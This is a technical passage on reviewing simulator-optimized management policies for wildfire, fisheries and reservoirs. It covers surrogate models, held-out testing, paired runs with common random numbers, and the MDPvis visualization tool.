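| 3 | How intense the fire is likely to be, on a dryness scale | 4, each from 0 to 100 |
| 4 | How close the date is to the start or end of the fire season | 8, each from 0 to 90 days |

Every branch has its own threshold, so the number of thresholds doubles at each level. The optimizer sets 14 of them, and the tree has 16 possible paths.

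After discussions with land managers, McGregor and colleagues chose 8 days because weather forecasts reach about that far. A manager can ask whether the simulated policy used the true future weather or a forecast with realistic errors. If it used the true weather, the simulation exaggerates how well this split would work.

The fuel split uses the total fuel across the whole landscape. That total could be the same whether heavy fuel is scattered through the forest or concentrated near a town, and the tree has no variable for where the fire starts. Many managers would want to treat those cases differently, and they can spot the omission in a minute.

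The third split uses the Energy Release Component, a common measure of how dry the fuel is. A manager can look up its value for past fires and trace each fire through the tree to see whether the decision makes sense. The manager can also compare branches. Suppose the tree suppresses a fire at a dryness of 60 when a storm is coming but lets it burn at 60 when no storm is expected. That looks backwards, but it could be justified, because a longer fire clears more undergrowth and some reward functions favour that.

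The season matters because eastern Oregon often gets rain in late spring and early autumn, so fires near either end of the season are less likely to burn for long. If the autumn rains now arrive later than in the simulator's weather records, the policy may let fires burn on dates that are no longer safe.

Some thresholds matter much more than others. A fuel threshold of 1,000,000 pixels effectively disables the split. McGregor and colleagues found that the best policies usually treat most fires alike and make exceptions for a few. Some paths may therefore receive only a handful of simulated fires, and their thresholds could be due to chance. A reviewer should ask how many fires followed each path.

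Reading the decision tree won't always explain the policy. The timber companies' tree doesn't show why letting fires burn raises simulated harvests, and McGregor and colleagues would generally have expected the opposite. To find the reason, a reviewer has to look at how the harvest scheduler responds to the size, age and species of the forest's trees.

### Harvest rules and neural networks

Fishery managers often use even shorter rules. The Canadian government recommends a precautionary rule with three numbers: a lower stock level X₁, an upper stock level X₂ and a maximum harvest rate Y.

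- Below X₁, the harvest rate is zero.
- Between X₁ and X₂, it is Y × (stock − X₁) / (X₂ − X₁).
- Above X₂, it is Y.

Under the conventional settings in the walleye study, Y is the best constant harvest rate, and X₁ and X₂ are 40% and 80% of the average stock at that rate. A biologist can check whether X₁ is high enough for walleye to recover.

The AI Economist, a research project at the software company Salesforce, used a different simple form in a 2021 study of US pandemic policy. Its log-linear policies gave each input a weight, and the weighted sum determined how likely each level of restrictions was. An epidemiologist can see from the weights whether a higher vaccination rate loosens or tightens restrictions, but has to combine many weights to predict a decision.

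A neural network combines its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and its thousands of parameters mean little individually. It can still be readable if it has few inputs. One of the walleye networks uses only the size of the stock, so a biologist can read its harvest rates from a single curve. *Pretty darn good control* modeled three species, so it could chart only slices of its policy. No chart would be enough for a network that used all 13 million values of the Deschutes landscape, and a reviewer would have to use sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs matter.

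### What a simple rule gives up

In the July 2025 version of the walleye study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared simple and neural rules by running each rule in 500 simulations of 1,000 years. They scored the rules on total catch, steady catch (which gives less credit for very large harvests) and trophy fish. The average scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
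|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, conventional settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, optimized settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network using stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network using stock size and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total and steady catch, the networks did no better than a rule with three numbers. Very different rules also gave similar total catches. The optimized precautionary rule takes up to 63% of the fish in a year and the constant rule takes 13%, yet their scores differ by less than 7%, so managers can choose between them on other grounds, such as how often the fishery would close.

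A neural network clearly outperformed the other rules only when the goal was trophy fish, and it was the only rule tested for that goal that used the mean weight of the fish. The network without mean weight did worse than a constant harvest rate, so the gain depended on that input. The study didn't test a simple rule that used mean weight as well, so it's unknown whether the gain also required a neural network.

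The scores also show that the optimizers sometimes missed better policies. For trophy fish, the optimized precautionary rule scored 89, but the conventional settings, which are three other numbers in the same formula, scored 91. On steady catch, the network with two inputs could have matched the constant rate by ignoring mean weight, but it scored 10 points less. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of trouble. In Rawat's own simulations, exact methods generally matched or beat it on problems small enough to solve exactly. Without the baselines, a reviewer of the walleye rules would have had no reason to suspect that the optimizers had missed anything better.

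Carl Boettiger's group at Berkeley, which worked on both fishery studies, argues that simplicity can make policies worse. Researchers have usually simplified their models until they could find the best policy exactly. *Pretty darn good control* argues for solving a more realistic model approximately instead. It compared neural networks with two traditional rules in four simulated ecosystems. One rule is to catch a constant share of the stock, and the other is to catch only the stock above a fixed level.

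With one species, the network arrived at the fixed-level rule, which is probably close to the best possible. With three species and one fishery, all the policies performed similarly. When the fleet caught two of the three species, the network earned more and rarely caused a near-extinction, while the traditional rules often did. It kept this advantage when the growth rate of one species halved over a century. The third species preyed on the other two, and the network reduced fishing when this predator became scarce, whereas the traditional rules did not take its numbers into account.

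This is good evidence that a rule based on one species can fail in a more complicated ecosystem, but weaker evidence for using a neural policy in a real fishery. The traditional rules had been tuned in the same three-species simulator, so the experiment compared flexible and rigid rules within one model and did not test solutions derived from a cruder model. The simulated managers also knew the exact size of every population. The network usually kept its advantage when the team varied the simulator's parameters at random, but they trained a new network for each variation. A real manager has to use a policy trained on parameters that may be wrong.

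The network for one species also had a flaw that the precautionary rule can't have. It stopped fishing when the stock was low, as it should, but fished hard again when the stock was close to extinction. The team attributes this to early training, when extinction was imminent and catching the last fish gave the highest reward. Later the stock almost never fell that far, so training didn't correct the behavior, and the flaw barely affected the network's average score. But if disease killed most of a real stock, the policy could recommend catching much of what was left. Under the precautionary rule, the harvest rate never rises as the stock falls, whatever settings the optimizer picks.

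A small class of rules can still contain bad ones. For trophy fish, the optimizer set X₁ to zero, so the rule never closes the fishery completely. A reviewer can see that immediately and ask for a higher value.

### Extracting a readable rule from a network

Developers sometimes propose, as a compromise, training a network and then fitting a simpler policy to its decisions. *Pretty darn good control* tested something similar by fitting a smooth surface to the network's decisions. In the hardest ecosystem, the smoothed policy also outscored the traditional rules, and it was easier to interpret than the network. But in the one-species ecosystem, it reproduced the network's heavy fishing near extinction. For the three-species ecosystems, the team sampled the network's decisions mainly at population sizes common in the simulations, so the fit was least reliable in unusual situations.

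Extracting a rule from the network is a reasonable compromise only if managers then use that rule. If they keep using the network, the reviewers have approved a different policy from the one in use. A rule that replaces the network needs its own score and checks, especially in situations the network rarely encountered.

A network may be more useful as a source of ideas. The trophy network waited for a large generation to mature, which took about 8 to 15 years. A biologist could turn that pattern into a short rule that stops fishing when the mean weight drops and allows a large harvest once it recovers, then ask the developers to run it. If the short rule achieves most of the extra 30%, managers don't need the network.

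## Re-scoring the policy on runs it was not tuned on

Developers usually present a policy, whether it is a neural network or a short rule copied from one, with the score that got it selected in the search. The optimizer's curse has probably inflated that score, and if the search used a surrogate, the score didn't come from the full simulator. Re-scoring means running the finished policy again under conditions that played no part in choosing it. The developers should freeze the policy first, because adjusting it after seeing the new scores would continue the search.

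The first three steps below each change one thing, so a clear fall in the score points to a cause.

1. Run the policy with fresh random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random-number generator, and a new seed produces new storms and lightning. A fall at this step means that luck helped the policy win.
2. Run it in the full simulator instead of the surrogate. A further fall comes from errors in the surrogate.
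3. Run it with weather or river-flow records that the developers kept out of the search. If the score falls again, the policy probably suits the particular droughts and floods in the training record.
4. Run the baseline policies through the same simulated weather, and compare the results run by run.
5. Run the historical policy through the recorded weather, and compare the simulation with what really happened.

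### How the wildfire surrogate builds a rollout

The wildfire project shows what can go wrong when a surrogate stands in for the full simulator. McGregor and colleagues adapted Model-Free Monte Carlo (MFMC), which uses a database of the full simulator's earlier runs instead of equations for how a forest changes. To fill the database, they simulated a century under each of 360 "seed policies" in the full simulator, which could take up to 2,520 hours in total. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed.

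MFMC then simulates a new policy as follows.

1. The policy chooses an action for the current situation.
2. The program searches the database for the entry with the most similar situation and the same or a similar action.
3. It takes the reward and the next situation from that entry.
4. It deletes the entry, so that no rollout can use it twice, and returns to the first step until the century is over.

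This stitching works well when a few numbers describe the situation. But almost no stored wildfire will match a new one in landscape, ignition point and hourly weather at once. The number of stored rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

McGregor and colleagues' variant, MFMCi, leaves some variables out of the matching (the "i" stands for independencies). Neither the manager's decisions nor the state of the forest affects the weather or where lightning strikes. MFMCi therefore searches only for an entry with a similar landscape, and uses that entry's weather and ignition point. The policy then decides what to do about that fire, and the program looks up the result.

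Each database entry must contain results for both suppressing the fire and letting it burn. Suppose the seed policies suppressed fires only on dry days, and the database held only the results of the actions they took. Whenever the new policy chose to suppress, the program would have to use a stored fire that was suppressed, and all of those occurred on dry days. The simulated weather would then depend on the policy. To prevent this, McGregor and colleagues simulated both actions at every stored decision and called the result a debiased database.

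MFMCi also requires the weather at one fire to be independent of the weather at earlier fires. In a simulator with droughts lasting several years, the developers would have to include the drought in the matching.

The published procedure uses no random draws, so rerunning it with a new seed would return the same 30 rollouts for the same policy, database and starting landscape. To separate luck from surrogate error, the developers would need to build a second database from new full-simulator runs or keep part of the first one out of the search.

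### How distance shows that a policy has left the data

MFMCi always finds a nearest entry, even if nothing in the database is close. The distance to that entry is therefore a useful warning. McGregor and colleagues calculated it from seven summaries of the landscape, including canopy height, tree density and the number of pixels with a high fuel load:

distance = √[Σ ((aᵢ − bᵢ) / sᵢ)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of summary i in the current and stored landscapes, and sᵢ is that summary's standard deviation. A distance of 1 could mean that the landscapes differ by one standard deviation in canopy height and match in everything else. The program also gave the year a very large weight so that it would match only landscapes from the same year of the simulation.

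Suppose no stored landscape in year 60 has more than 500,000 high-fuel pixels, and the new policy produces one with 520,000. If the standard deviation of that count is 80,000, the distance to any stored landscape is at least 0.25. The rollout jumps to a stored landscape and continues from there, so it loses at least 20,000 high-fuel pixels. If this happens at ten successive fires, the surrogate removes at least 200,000 pixels, although no single jump looks large. A reviewer should ask how large the distance is at every step and whether the jumps tend to go in the same direction.

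McGregor and colleagues also give a bound on the surrogate's average error:

|surrogate value − full-simulator value| ≤ C × α

α is the greatest distance from any possible landscape to the stored landscapes still available to match it. C depends on the length of the rollout and on how sharply rewards and later landscapes respond to small differences. For a rollout of 100 steps in which small differences neither grow nor shrink, C is 5,050 times the largest change in one step's reward per unit of distance. If that change is 0.1 points and α is 0.2, the bound is 101 points, which is too loose to certify a score. The theory also assumes that the database covers every possible situation, which McGregor and colleagues say is impossible for a landscape this complex. The distances can show where the surrogate is least reliable, but they can't be converted into a realistic margin of error.

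A small distance can also be misleading, because the seven summaries, like the fuel split in the decision tree, do not account for where the fuel lies on the landscape.

McGregor and colleagues tested how well the surrogate generalized by simulating one policy from each of three classes. The database contained only intensity policies, which decide based on the date and the weather at ignition. For each policy, they compared the surrogate with 30 full-simulator rollouts by measuring the gap between the two medians in every year for 20 variables, such as area burned and timber harvested.

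- The intensity policy suppressed about 60% of fires. Every method reproduced it well, and so did rollouts picked at random from the database, so this test was too easy to reveal much.
- The location policy suppressed fires in the top half of the map and let the rest burn, as managers might if houses stood in one half. Ordinary MFMC had a large error that did not shrink as the database grew. MFMCi's error fell quickly with the debiased database. With a database that held only one action per decision, it needed about 40,000 entries to catch up.
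- The fuel policy suppressed fires once 30% of the landscape had a high fuel load, which happened within seven time steps. Here the database with one action per decision did better, because it forced the program to jump to a rollout that went on suppressing fires.

These results are encouraging for MFMCi, which reproduced results for policies unlike any in its database. But the test covered only one policy from each class and compared only medians. A surrogate can get the median area burned right and still miss the rare, very large fire that would make a manager reject the policy.

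### The 2017 wildfire validation

McGregor and colleagues then used this surrogate to optimize the 14-threshold decision tree. Their optimizer, SMAC, fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried policies. In each round, it screens about 10,000 candidates with this model, picks five whose predicted scores are high or uncertain, and adds five at random. The surrogate then scores each of the ten with 30 rollouts.

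They repeated the search for four reward functions, representing timber companies, home owners, politicians who don't pay for firefighting, and a composite of all the interests. They then ran each of the four winning policies in the full simulator at least 50 times. For comparison, they tested suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn, and scored the policies under all four reward functions. If the two simple policies also had 50 runs each, the validation took at least 300 runs, or up to 2,100 hours of computing.

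The surrogate's estimates were too high for all four winning policies. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer fitting noise in the scores. That is probably part of the reason, but there may be other causes that the experiment can't separate from it.

All four estimates lay within the interquartile range of the full-simulator results, the range covered by the middle half of the rollouts. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the surrogate gives an accurate picture of the rewards. Falling within that range is a weak test, because the range shows how much single rollouts vary, while the estimate is supposed to predict their average. If the scores of single rollouts were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 40 points, the middle half would extend about 27 points either side of the average, so an estimate 25 points too high would pass. Fifty runs would determine the average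 to within about 11 points, with 95% confidence, and the reviewer should compare the estimate with that narrower range.

Only the home-owner policy was clearly better than the others under its own reward function. For the other three reward functions, McGregor and colleagues say that 50 runs are generally too few to tell which policy is best. The optimized policies may still be better under those functions, but a manager could not yet justify choosing one over the much simpler rule of letting every fire burn.

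### How many runs are enough

Before ordering runs, a reviewer should decide on the smallest gain that would justify changing the current policy. The number of runs then depends on how much the results vary. If the two policies face the same weather and lightning in each pair of runs, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the gain to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d. If each policy has its own separate weather, s is the standard deviation of a single policy's scores and the number of runs per policy is twice as large as the formula gives.

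The table shows the cost of detecting a gain of 5 points with the wildfire simulator, using invented but plausible standard deviations.

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Runs per policy | Total runs | Computing time at 7 hours a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 20, for the differences | 126 | 252 | 1,764 hours |
| Unpaired | 40, for each policy's scores | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 14,000 hours |

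On one computer, the paired comparison would take about 10 weeks and the unpaired one about 19 months. Runs don't depend on each other, so 42 computers could finish the paired comparison in 42 hours. With only 50 runs per policy, as in the 2017 validation, an unpaired comparison would reliably detect only gains of about 22 points or more, while a paired one would reliably detect gains as small as about 8 points.

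The value of s isn't known in advance, but 20 or 30 pilot pairs give a rough estimate. Halving the gain to be detected, from 5 points to 2.5, would quadruple the number of runs required.

Pairing works because bad weather hurts both policies, so much of its effect cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, give the standard formula:

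var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

X and Y are the two policies' scores, and the covariance measures how much they vary together. In the example, each variance is 1,600, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 3,200 to 400. This requires a correlation of 0.875 between the scores. If the policies respond very differently to the same weather, the correlation will be lower and pairing will reduce the variance less.

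Giving both runs the same seed usually does not give them the same random events, because many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence. Suppose one policy suppresses a fire, and the simulator uses the next number to decide how long containment takes. The other policy lets the fire burn, so its simulator uses that number for the next lightning strike. From then on, the two runs use each number for different purposes, and their weather no longer matches. Klein and colleagues point out that in epidemic models the resulting noise can make a purely beneficial vaccine appear to increase disease.

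Their solution gives each kind of random decision its own sequence of random numbers, restarts the sequences from a known point at every time step, and assigns each simulated person a fixed place in them. A person who faces the same decision on the same day gets the same random number in both runs. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. A simpler method works for the wildfire simulator's weather and lightning, because no policy affects them. The developers can generate a century of both in advance, save it, and use the same file to test every policy. A bug in the random-number code can break the pairing without anyone noticing, so the reviewer should check that the first few storms are the same in both runs.

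These sample sizes are for comparing averages. A disaster that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 28% chance of not appearing in any of a policy's 126 runs, so a reviewer concerned about rare disasters needs more runs or runs that start under extreme conditions.

### Held-out records

The full-simulator runs in the wildfire validation used weather from the same 25-year record as the surrogate's database, so they tested the surrogate but did not show how the policies would perform in weather outside that record. Reservoir engineers have studied this problem more closely, because a policy tuned to a short record of river flow can fit the particular sequence of floods and droughts in that record.

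Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*, looked for ways to prevent this at Folsom Reservoir in California. Their policies were decision trees, like the wildfire policy. The *Data Repository for 'Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting'* (2020) contains 30 trees trained on the inflows of 1982 to 2016, and 30 more, each trained on a different reshuffling of those inflows. A reconstruction of the river's annual flow back to the year 900 guided the reshuffling. The team tested the policies on inflows based on the years 1923 to 1981.

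Choosing among trees by their performance on separate validation data, and combining the decisions of several trees in certain ways, gave better results on the unfamiliar inflows. The final test needs a third set of data that developers use only once. If they try 30 trees on the test data and report the best, the optimizer's curse returns. Combining trees also makes the policy harder to follow, because a manager can work through one tree by hand but would struggle with the joint decision of many.

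A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained policies for the Bansagar Dam on data from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on later data. Most of the policies did much better than a human-written rule, but one trained directly on the recorded inflows did poorly on the later ones, possibly because it had fitted the record too closely. The data ended in December 2019, so the test period was too short to establish the cause.

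When the record is short, developers can hold out one year at a time. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 California reservoirs in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*. Dam operators there must keep part of each reservoir empty in the wet season to catch floods. The optimized policies allowed a higher water level, but released water early if too many inflow forecasts for the next 14 days showed the reservoir rising above its limit. When the optimizer had all the data from 2013 to 2023, the policies stored an extra 8.1% of capacity on average, and no reservoir exceeded its maximum safe release.

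Taylor and colleagues then left out each year in turn, optimized on the rest and tested the policy on the missing year. Three reservoirs now exceeded the safe release, on 20 days in total. Nineteen of those days were in 2017, when floods came in quick succession and the training years contained nothing similar. Without 2017 in the record, the test would have found almost nothing wrong. Average storage at Pardee Reservoir changed by only 0.14%, although the dam exceeded its safe release on seven days. A reviewer should therefore ask for counts of serious failures as well as average scores, and for the results of the worst held-out year.

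To fix this, the team limited how far each policy could raise the water level. They set a stricter limit if the largest flood in the training data was small compared with the largest in the 1994 to 2013 record. In a second test, no reservoir exceeded the safe release, and average storage fell by only 4%. This is good evidence for the limit, though slightly weaker than it looks, because the team designed the limit after seeing the failures and tested it on the same years.

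Their study also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Besides the existing rules, they tested a version with a higher water level but no forecasts. This version stored most of the extra water, largely because the period was dry and had few big floods. But it had to release water at the maximum safe rate more often, and the forecasts helped mainly by avoiding those releases. If the team had compared the new policies only with the existing rules, the forecasts would have seemed responsible for all the extra water.

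Even a long record contains few extreme floods, so newer work also creates artificial ones. CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026), a notice from a research centre for extreme weather in the western United States, describes such a test for Lake Oroville. The researchers scaled up four historical floods to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years, and generated 100 alternative sets of forecasts for them. One policy, which recalculated the best releases every day, did well with the original forecasts but much less consistently with the alternatives, so a reviewer who had seen only the original forecasts would have overrated it.

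Policies trained on artificial forecasts were the most robust to forecast errors. According to Taylor's abstract of the 2026 study, leaving the largest historical flood out of the training data did no harm if the policy gave enough priority to flood safety. The 2024 results had suggested that training needed to include large floods, so a cautious reward function may partly make up for a short record.

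Past records can't show how a policy will perform in a different climate. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, used 97 climate projections for northern California, training policies on some and testing them on others. Average river flow at the end of the century ranged from about half the historical level to 50% above it. Policies did best in both wetter and drier futures when trained on the projections in which the current rules fell furthest short of what a manager with perfect foresight could achieve. A reviewer can ask for the same kind of split, with the driest and wettest projections held out for testing.

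### Replaying the historical policy

So far every score has come from a simulator. In a historical replay, developers simulate the policy that managers actually followed, using the recorded weather, and compare the output with what happened. For the Deschutes, they could simulate suppressing every fire from 1985 to 2009, with the recorded lightning and weather, and compare the area burned with the Forest Service's records. If the simulator can't reproduce the results of the old policy, experts have little reason to trust its predictions for a new one.

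Taylor and colleagues' simulator of the existing reservoir rules reproduced observed storage from 2009 to 2023 with an average R² of 0.865, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fit is good, but the developers had adjusted the simulator's parameters to the same years. Storage also rises and falls with the seasons, so a model can match it well overall and still be wrong on the few days when a flood arrives. Some of the mismatch comes from operators' decisions rather than hydrology, because the simulated operators followed fixed rules while the real ones sometimes used forecasts informally or changed their releases during repairs.

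The replay also prevents an unfair comparison. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) compared optimized policies with the observed operation of a group of reservoirs over four test years. Many of the policies did better on all four objectives, especially flood hazard. But the real operators were trying to maximize electricity revenue, which was not one of the four objectives, so they could have done well by their own standard and still scored worse on those four. Comparing a simulated policy with a real record also means that the simulator's errors affect only one of the two results. Developers should run the old policy in the simulator too, and compare the two simulated results.

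A replay may expose an error in the full simulator, but only if the error matters under the old policy. The other steps do not detect structural errors or bugs, because the surrogate's database, the paired runs and the runs with held-out weather all come from the same full simulator. For example, the bug that stopped large fires from spreading east could bias all these comparisons towards letting fires burn.

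## Inspecting simulated histories with interactive charts

A map of one large fire can reveal a bug like that, even though an average over hundreds of rollouts hides it. The wildfire team found the bug with MDPvis, a web-based tool for exploring rollouts. McGregor and colleagues designed it for domain experts as well as programmers. They had interviewed researchers who optimize policies in simulators and found that all of them relied on improvised testing methods and none used a general-purpose tool.

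Before a reviewer can inspect a policy in MDPvis, the developers must program their simulator to handle four kinds of request: for its adjustable parameters, for a set of rollouts, for a newly optimized policy, and for the details of a single state. The wildfire simulator needed only small additions to its code, so this is reasonable to ask of them.

### Working through MDPvis

1. Set the parameters. Separate panels control the reward function, the model and the policy. A reviewer might raise the value of timber, switch off part of the model, or make the policy suppress more fires on dry days.
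2. Generate rollouts under those settings.
3. Read the charts. Histograms show how a variable differs between rollouts at one time step, and fan charts show how it develops over time.
4. Filter to the extremes. If the reviewer selects the largest fires in one chart, all the other charts change to show only the rollouts that contain them.
5. Open a single state. When only a few rollouts remain, each appears as a line, and clicking on one brings up the simulator's own pictures of that moment. For the wildfire simulator, these are four maps of timber and fuel.
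6. Compare two policies. MDPvis keeps earlier sets of rollouts together with their settings, and can chart the difference between any two sets.
7. Change the reward function or the model, optimize again, and check whether the new policy differs in a sensible way.

A reviewer can filter and compare existing rollouts, but a new policy needs new ones. In the full wildfire simulator, 200 rollouts of 60 years each could take about 840 hours. The reviewer should therefore ask the developers to prepare the main sets of rollouts in advance.

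The surrogate is fast enough for interactive use, but it jumps between stored landscapes, so trees may appear or vanish from one map to the next for no ecological reason. Maps from the full simulator are better for judging whether a fire or forest behaves realistically.

The policy panel is of little use for a neural network, but the other charts still work, since they show what the policy did.

### Reading a fan chart

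A fan chart plots one variable, such as the area burned, against time. At each time step, MDPvis sorts the rollouts by that variable and draws a boundary at every tenth percentile. According to the key on the MDPvis website, the central band runs from the 40th to the 60th percentile, so it contains the middle fifth of the rollouts. The colours get paler away from the centre, and the outer edges mark the lowest and highest values. A wide fan means the outcome varies a lot between rollouts.

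If the fan shrinks to a single line, every rollout is the same. McGregor and colleagues saw this when they connected MDPvis to Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They had set the noise to 0.2, which should have made some of the car's actions random, but the chart of the car's position showed no variation. The software had ignored the setting because the parameter's name was capitalized inconsistently. Mountain Car's existing displays did not reveal the problem. The software's maintainers accepted a correction from McGregor and colleagues within a day.

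MDPvis sorts the rollouts again at every step, so the boundaries of a fan do not trace individual histories. Suppose each rollout has a 1% chance every year of a fire that burns half the landscape. About 45% of rollouts will contain such a fire over 60 years, but only about 1% will in any one year, so the 90th-percentile line is unlikely ever to show one. With 200 rollouts, the top edge will show such a fire in about 87% of years, which makes these fires look almost constant. To see how often they occur in a single forest, the reviewer has to look at individual rollouts.

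A fan chart can also hide cycles in this way. The walleye policy that waited years for a large generation to mature would produce fairly level bands if the big harvests came in different years across rollouts. A biologist looking only at the fan chart could miss that the fishery kept closing and reopening.

In comparison mode, MDPvis subtracts each boundary of one fan from the matching boundary of the other. A flat line at zero means the two policies produce the same range of outcomes, though not necessarily in the same rollouts. For example, disease might halve the stock in the odd-numbered rollouts under one policy and in the even-numbered ones under the other. The chart would show no difference, even though every pair of same-numbered rollouts differed greatly. If both policies faced the same weather, the reviewer should also ask for a chart of the differences within each pair.

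The outer bands are often the most important to a manager but are also the least certain. With 30 rollouts, only three lie above the 90th percentile. The surrogate's accuracy in these bands is unknown, because McGregor and colleagues tested only its medians.

### Six kinds of question

McGregor and colleagues list 26 questions for testing a simulator and its policies, grouped into six tasks. They illustrate the tasks with invented wildfire examples. Each example includes a picture of what a user should expect to see and another that suggests a bug.

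| Task | Question | Expected picture | Suspicious picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Do simulated conditions match the historical record? | Tree growth, converted to historical percentiles, forms level bands at the right heights | The bands wander or sit at the wrong heights |
| Outliers | Are the most extreme events realistic? | The largest fires stop at recently burned land | They burn straight across it |
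| Partition | Do two policies differ as they should? | Letting all fires burn at first burns more land than suppressing them, then less as fuel runs down | The extra area burned keeps growing |
| Optimization | Does the optimizer respond to a large change in the reward? | When worthless timber becomes very valuable, the new policy suppresses more fires | The policy stays the same |
| Uncertainty | Does the policy hold up under plausible changes to the simulator? | Better firefighting leaves the optimized policy unchanged | The policy changes in many places |
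| Sensitivity | Which conditions drive the policy's decisions? | The policy lets more fires burn at the start and end of the season | The date makes no difference |

The test of fit replaces each simulated value with its percentile in the historical data. If the simulator reproduces history, a tenth of its values should fall below the historical 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. The test is fairest when the simulator runs the historical policy, since a new policy may be meant to change the forest. The Deschutes simulator draws its weather from the historical record, so its simulated weather will pass this test almost automatically.

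Reviewers should examine outliers because an optimizer can gain reward from rare events. They should also examine rollouts in which the simulator crashed before the end. If it crashes mainly during very large fires and the developers leave those rollouts out of the average, a policy that causes such fires will look better than it is.

Partition means dividing the settings into groups that should produce similar or different results. It includes what may be a manager's most important comparison: whether the policy with the better average also has more disasters. To check, the reviewer can filter both sets of rollouts to the worst outcomes and count how many remain in each.

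The reviewer can test the optimizer by restarting the search from a completely different policy. In *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, the first paper on MDPvis, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues explain that a search that starts from a policy of suppressing every fire may end with one that keeps firefighting costs low, while a search that starts from a policy of letting every fire burn may end with one that favours ecological value. If the two searches end with different policies, at least one has probably missed the best policy.

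Another sensitivity question is whether a small change in the reward function leads to a different policy. McGregor and colleagues advise against relying on a policy that changes this easily. That advice is too strict when the old and new policies score almost the same under both reward functions, because choosing the wrong one would reduce the reward only slightly. Charts are well suited to studying changes in one or two settings at a time, while formal sensitivity measures can handle many inputs together.

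When a chart looks suspicious, either the expert or the simulator could be wrong. The optimization example assumes that more valuable timber justifies more firefighting. In the 2017 study, the timber companies' policy let most fires burn, so a reviewer who relied on that assumption would have reported a bug in the optimizer. The uncertainty example has a similar weakness, since better firefighting could be a good reason to suppress more fires.

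### What the forestry economists found

The forestry economists on the team tried MDPvis on their own wildfire simulator. They tested a policy defined by a weighted formula, in which each weight made suppression either more or less likely as a variable increased.

The economists first filtered the rollouts to the most extreme fires and opened their maps. One of the largest fires had a long straight edge because it had not spread east or south from where it started. Smaller fires had the same fault, but rectangular blocks of logging hid their outlines. The economists would probably have missed the bug if they had opened maps at random.

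The economists then compared suppressing every fire with letting every fire burn. The chart of decisions differed as expected, but the weather and the ignition dates also differed, even though both sets of rollouts used the same seed. The program was using up random numbers differently depending on the chosen action, which is the problem that Klein and colleagues describe in epidemic models. An optimizer could therefore have raised a policy's score by changing its actions until the seed happened to produce favourable weather. The economists noticed these small differences only because they knew there should have been none.

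The optimizer also performed poorly. Its policies beat simple baselines, but the economists could easily improve them by changing the weights by hand. When the team optimized over longer rollouts, they found a division by zero in the code that estimates a new policy's value from old rollouts. They suspected this bug caused the poor results but had not confirmed it. Any reviewer who can adjust a policy's parameters can run the same check by trying to improve the policy by hand and confirming any improvement in fresh rollouts.

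### Was the let-burn result a bug?

More surprisingly, the same comparison showed that letting every fire burn scored higher than suppressing every fire. Suppressing nearly all fires is common practice, so either the simulator was misleading or the practice is mistaken.

In McGregor and colleagues' 2015 simulations, even policies that chose carefully which fires to suppress did worse than letting them all burn. Timber harvests also hardly differed between policies, which was odd because protecting timber is a main reason to fight fires. The team thought that the model might be wrong or that suppression might really have little long-run effect on harvests, but they could not yet tell which.

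The fuller paper on MDPvis, published online in 2016, explains the result. McGregor and colleagues filtered the rollouts to those with unusually large fires and saw that harvests rose immediately afterwards. In the simulator, the harvest limit depends on how fast the trees are growing. Slow growth keeps the limit low until a large fire leads to rapid regrowth, which raises it.

A forester can check this explanation without reading the code by finding out whether the harvest rule matches the regulations, whether trees regrow that quickly after a fire, and whether enough mature timber would be left to cut. McGregor and colleagues say that the harvest scheduler follows existing forest practice regulations, which supports a yes to the first question. The answers to the other two questions depend on the growth model and on how much timber each fire destroys.

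The team still had to repeat the comparison after fixing the bugs, because one bug had kept fires too small and made letting them burn look less damaging. The new comparisons showed that the policy changed harvests substantially only when old trees dominated the landscape and growth stopped, which rarely happened in the model. In most cases, fighting fires cost money and produced no extra timber, so it was always better to let them burn.

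McGregor and colleagues then used MDPvis with other simulators of fires on US federal land. They concluded that the result, which had looked like a fault, reflected real trade-offs, apparently because of how harvests work there. They suggested that more interesting policy questions would require studying privately managed land or comparing policies optimized for different harvest levels. The agreement between simulators is useful evidence, but it is weaker if they share a growth model or a harvest rule.

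The explanation accounts well for the simulated score, but it is a weak argument for letting every fire burn. The reward function in the wildfire demonstration on the MDPvis website counts only timber harvests and firefighting costs, not smoke or danger to homes. If harvests stay the same whatever managers do, policies differ only in firefighting costs, so one that never fights fires must score highest. The home-owner policy from the 2017 study, whose reward function did count smoke, suppressed most fires.

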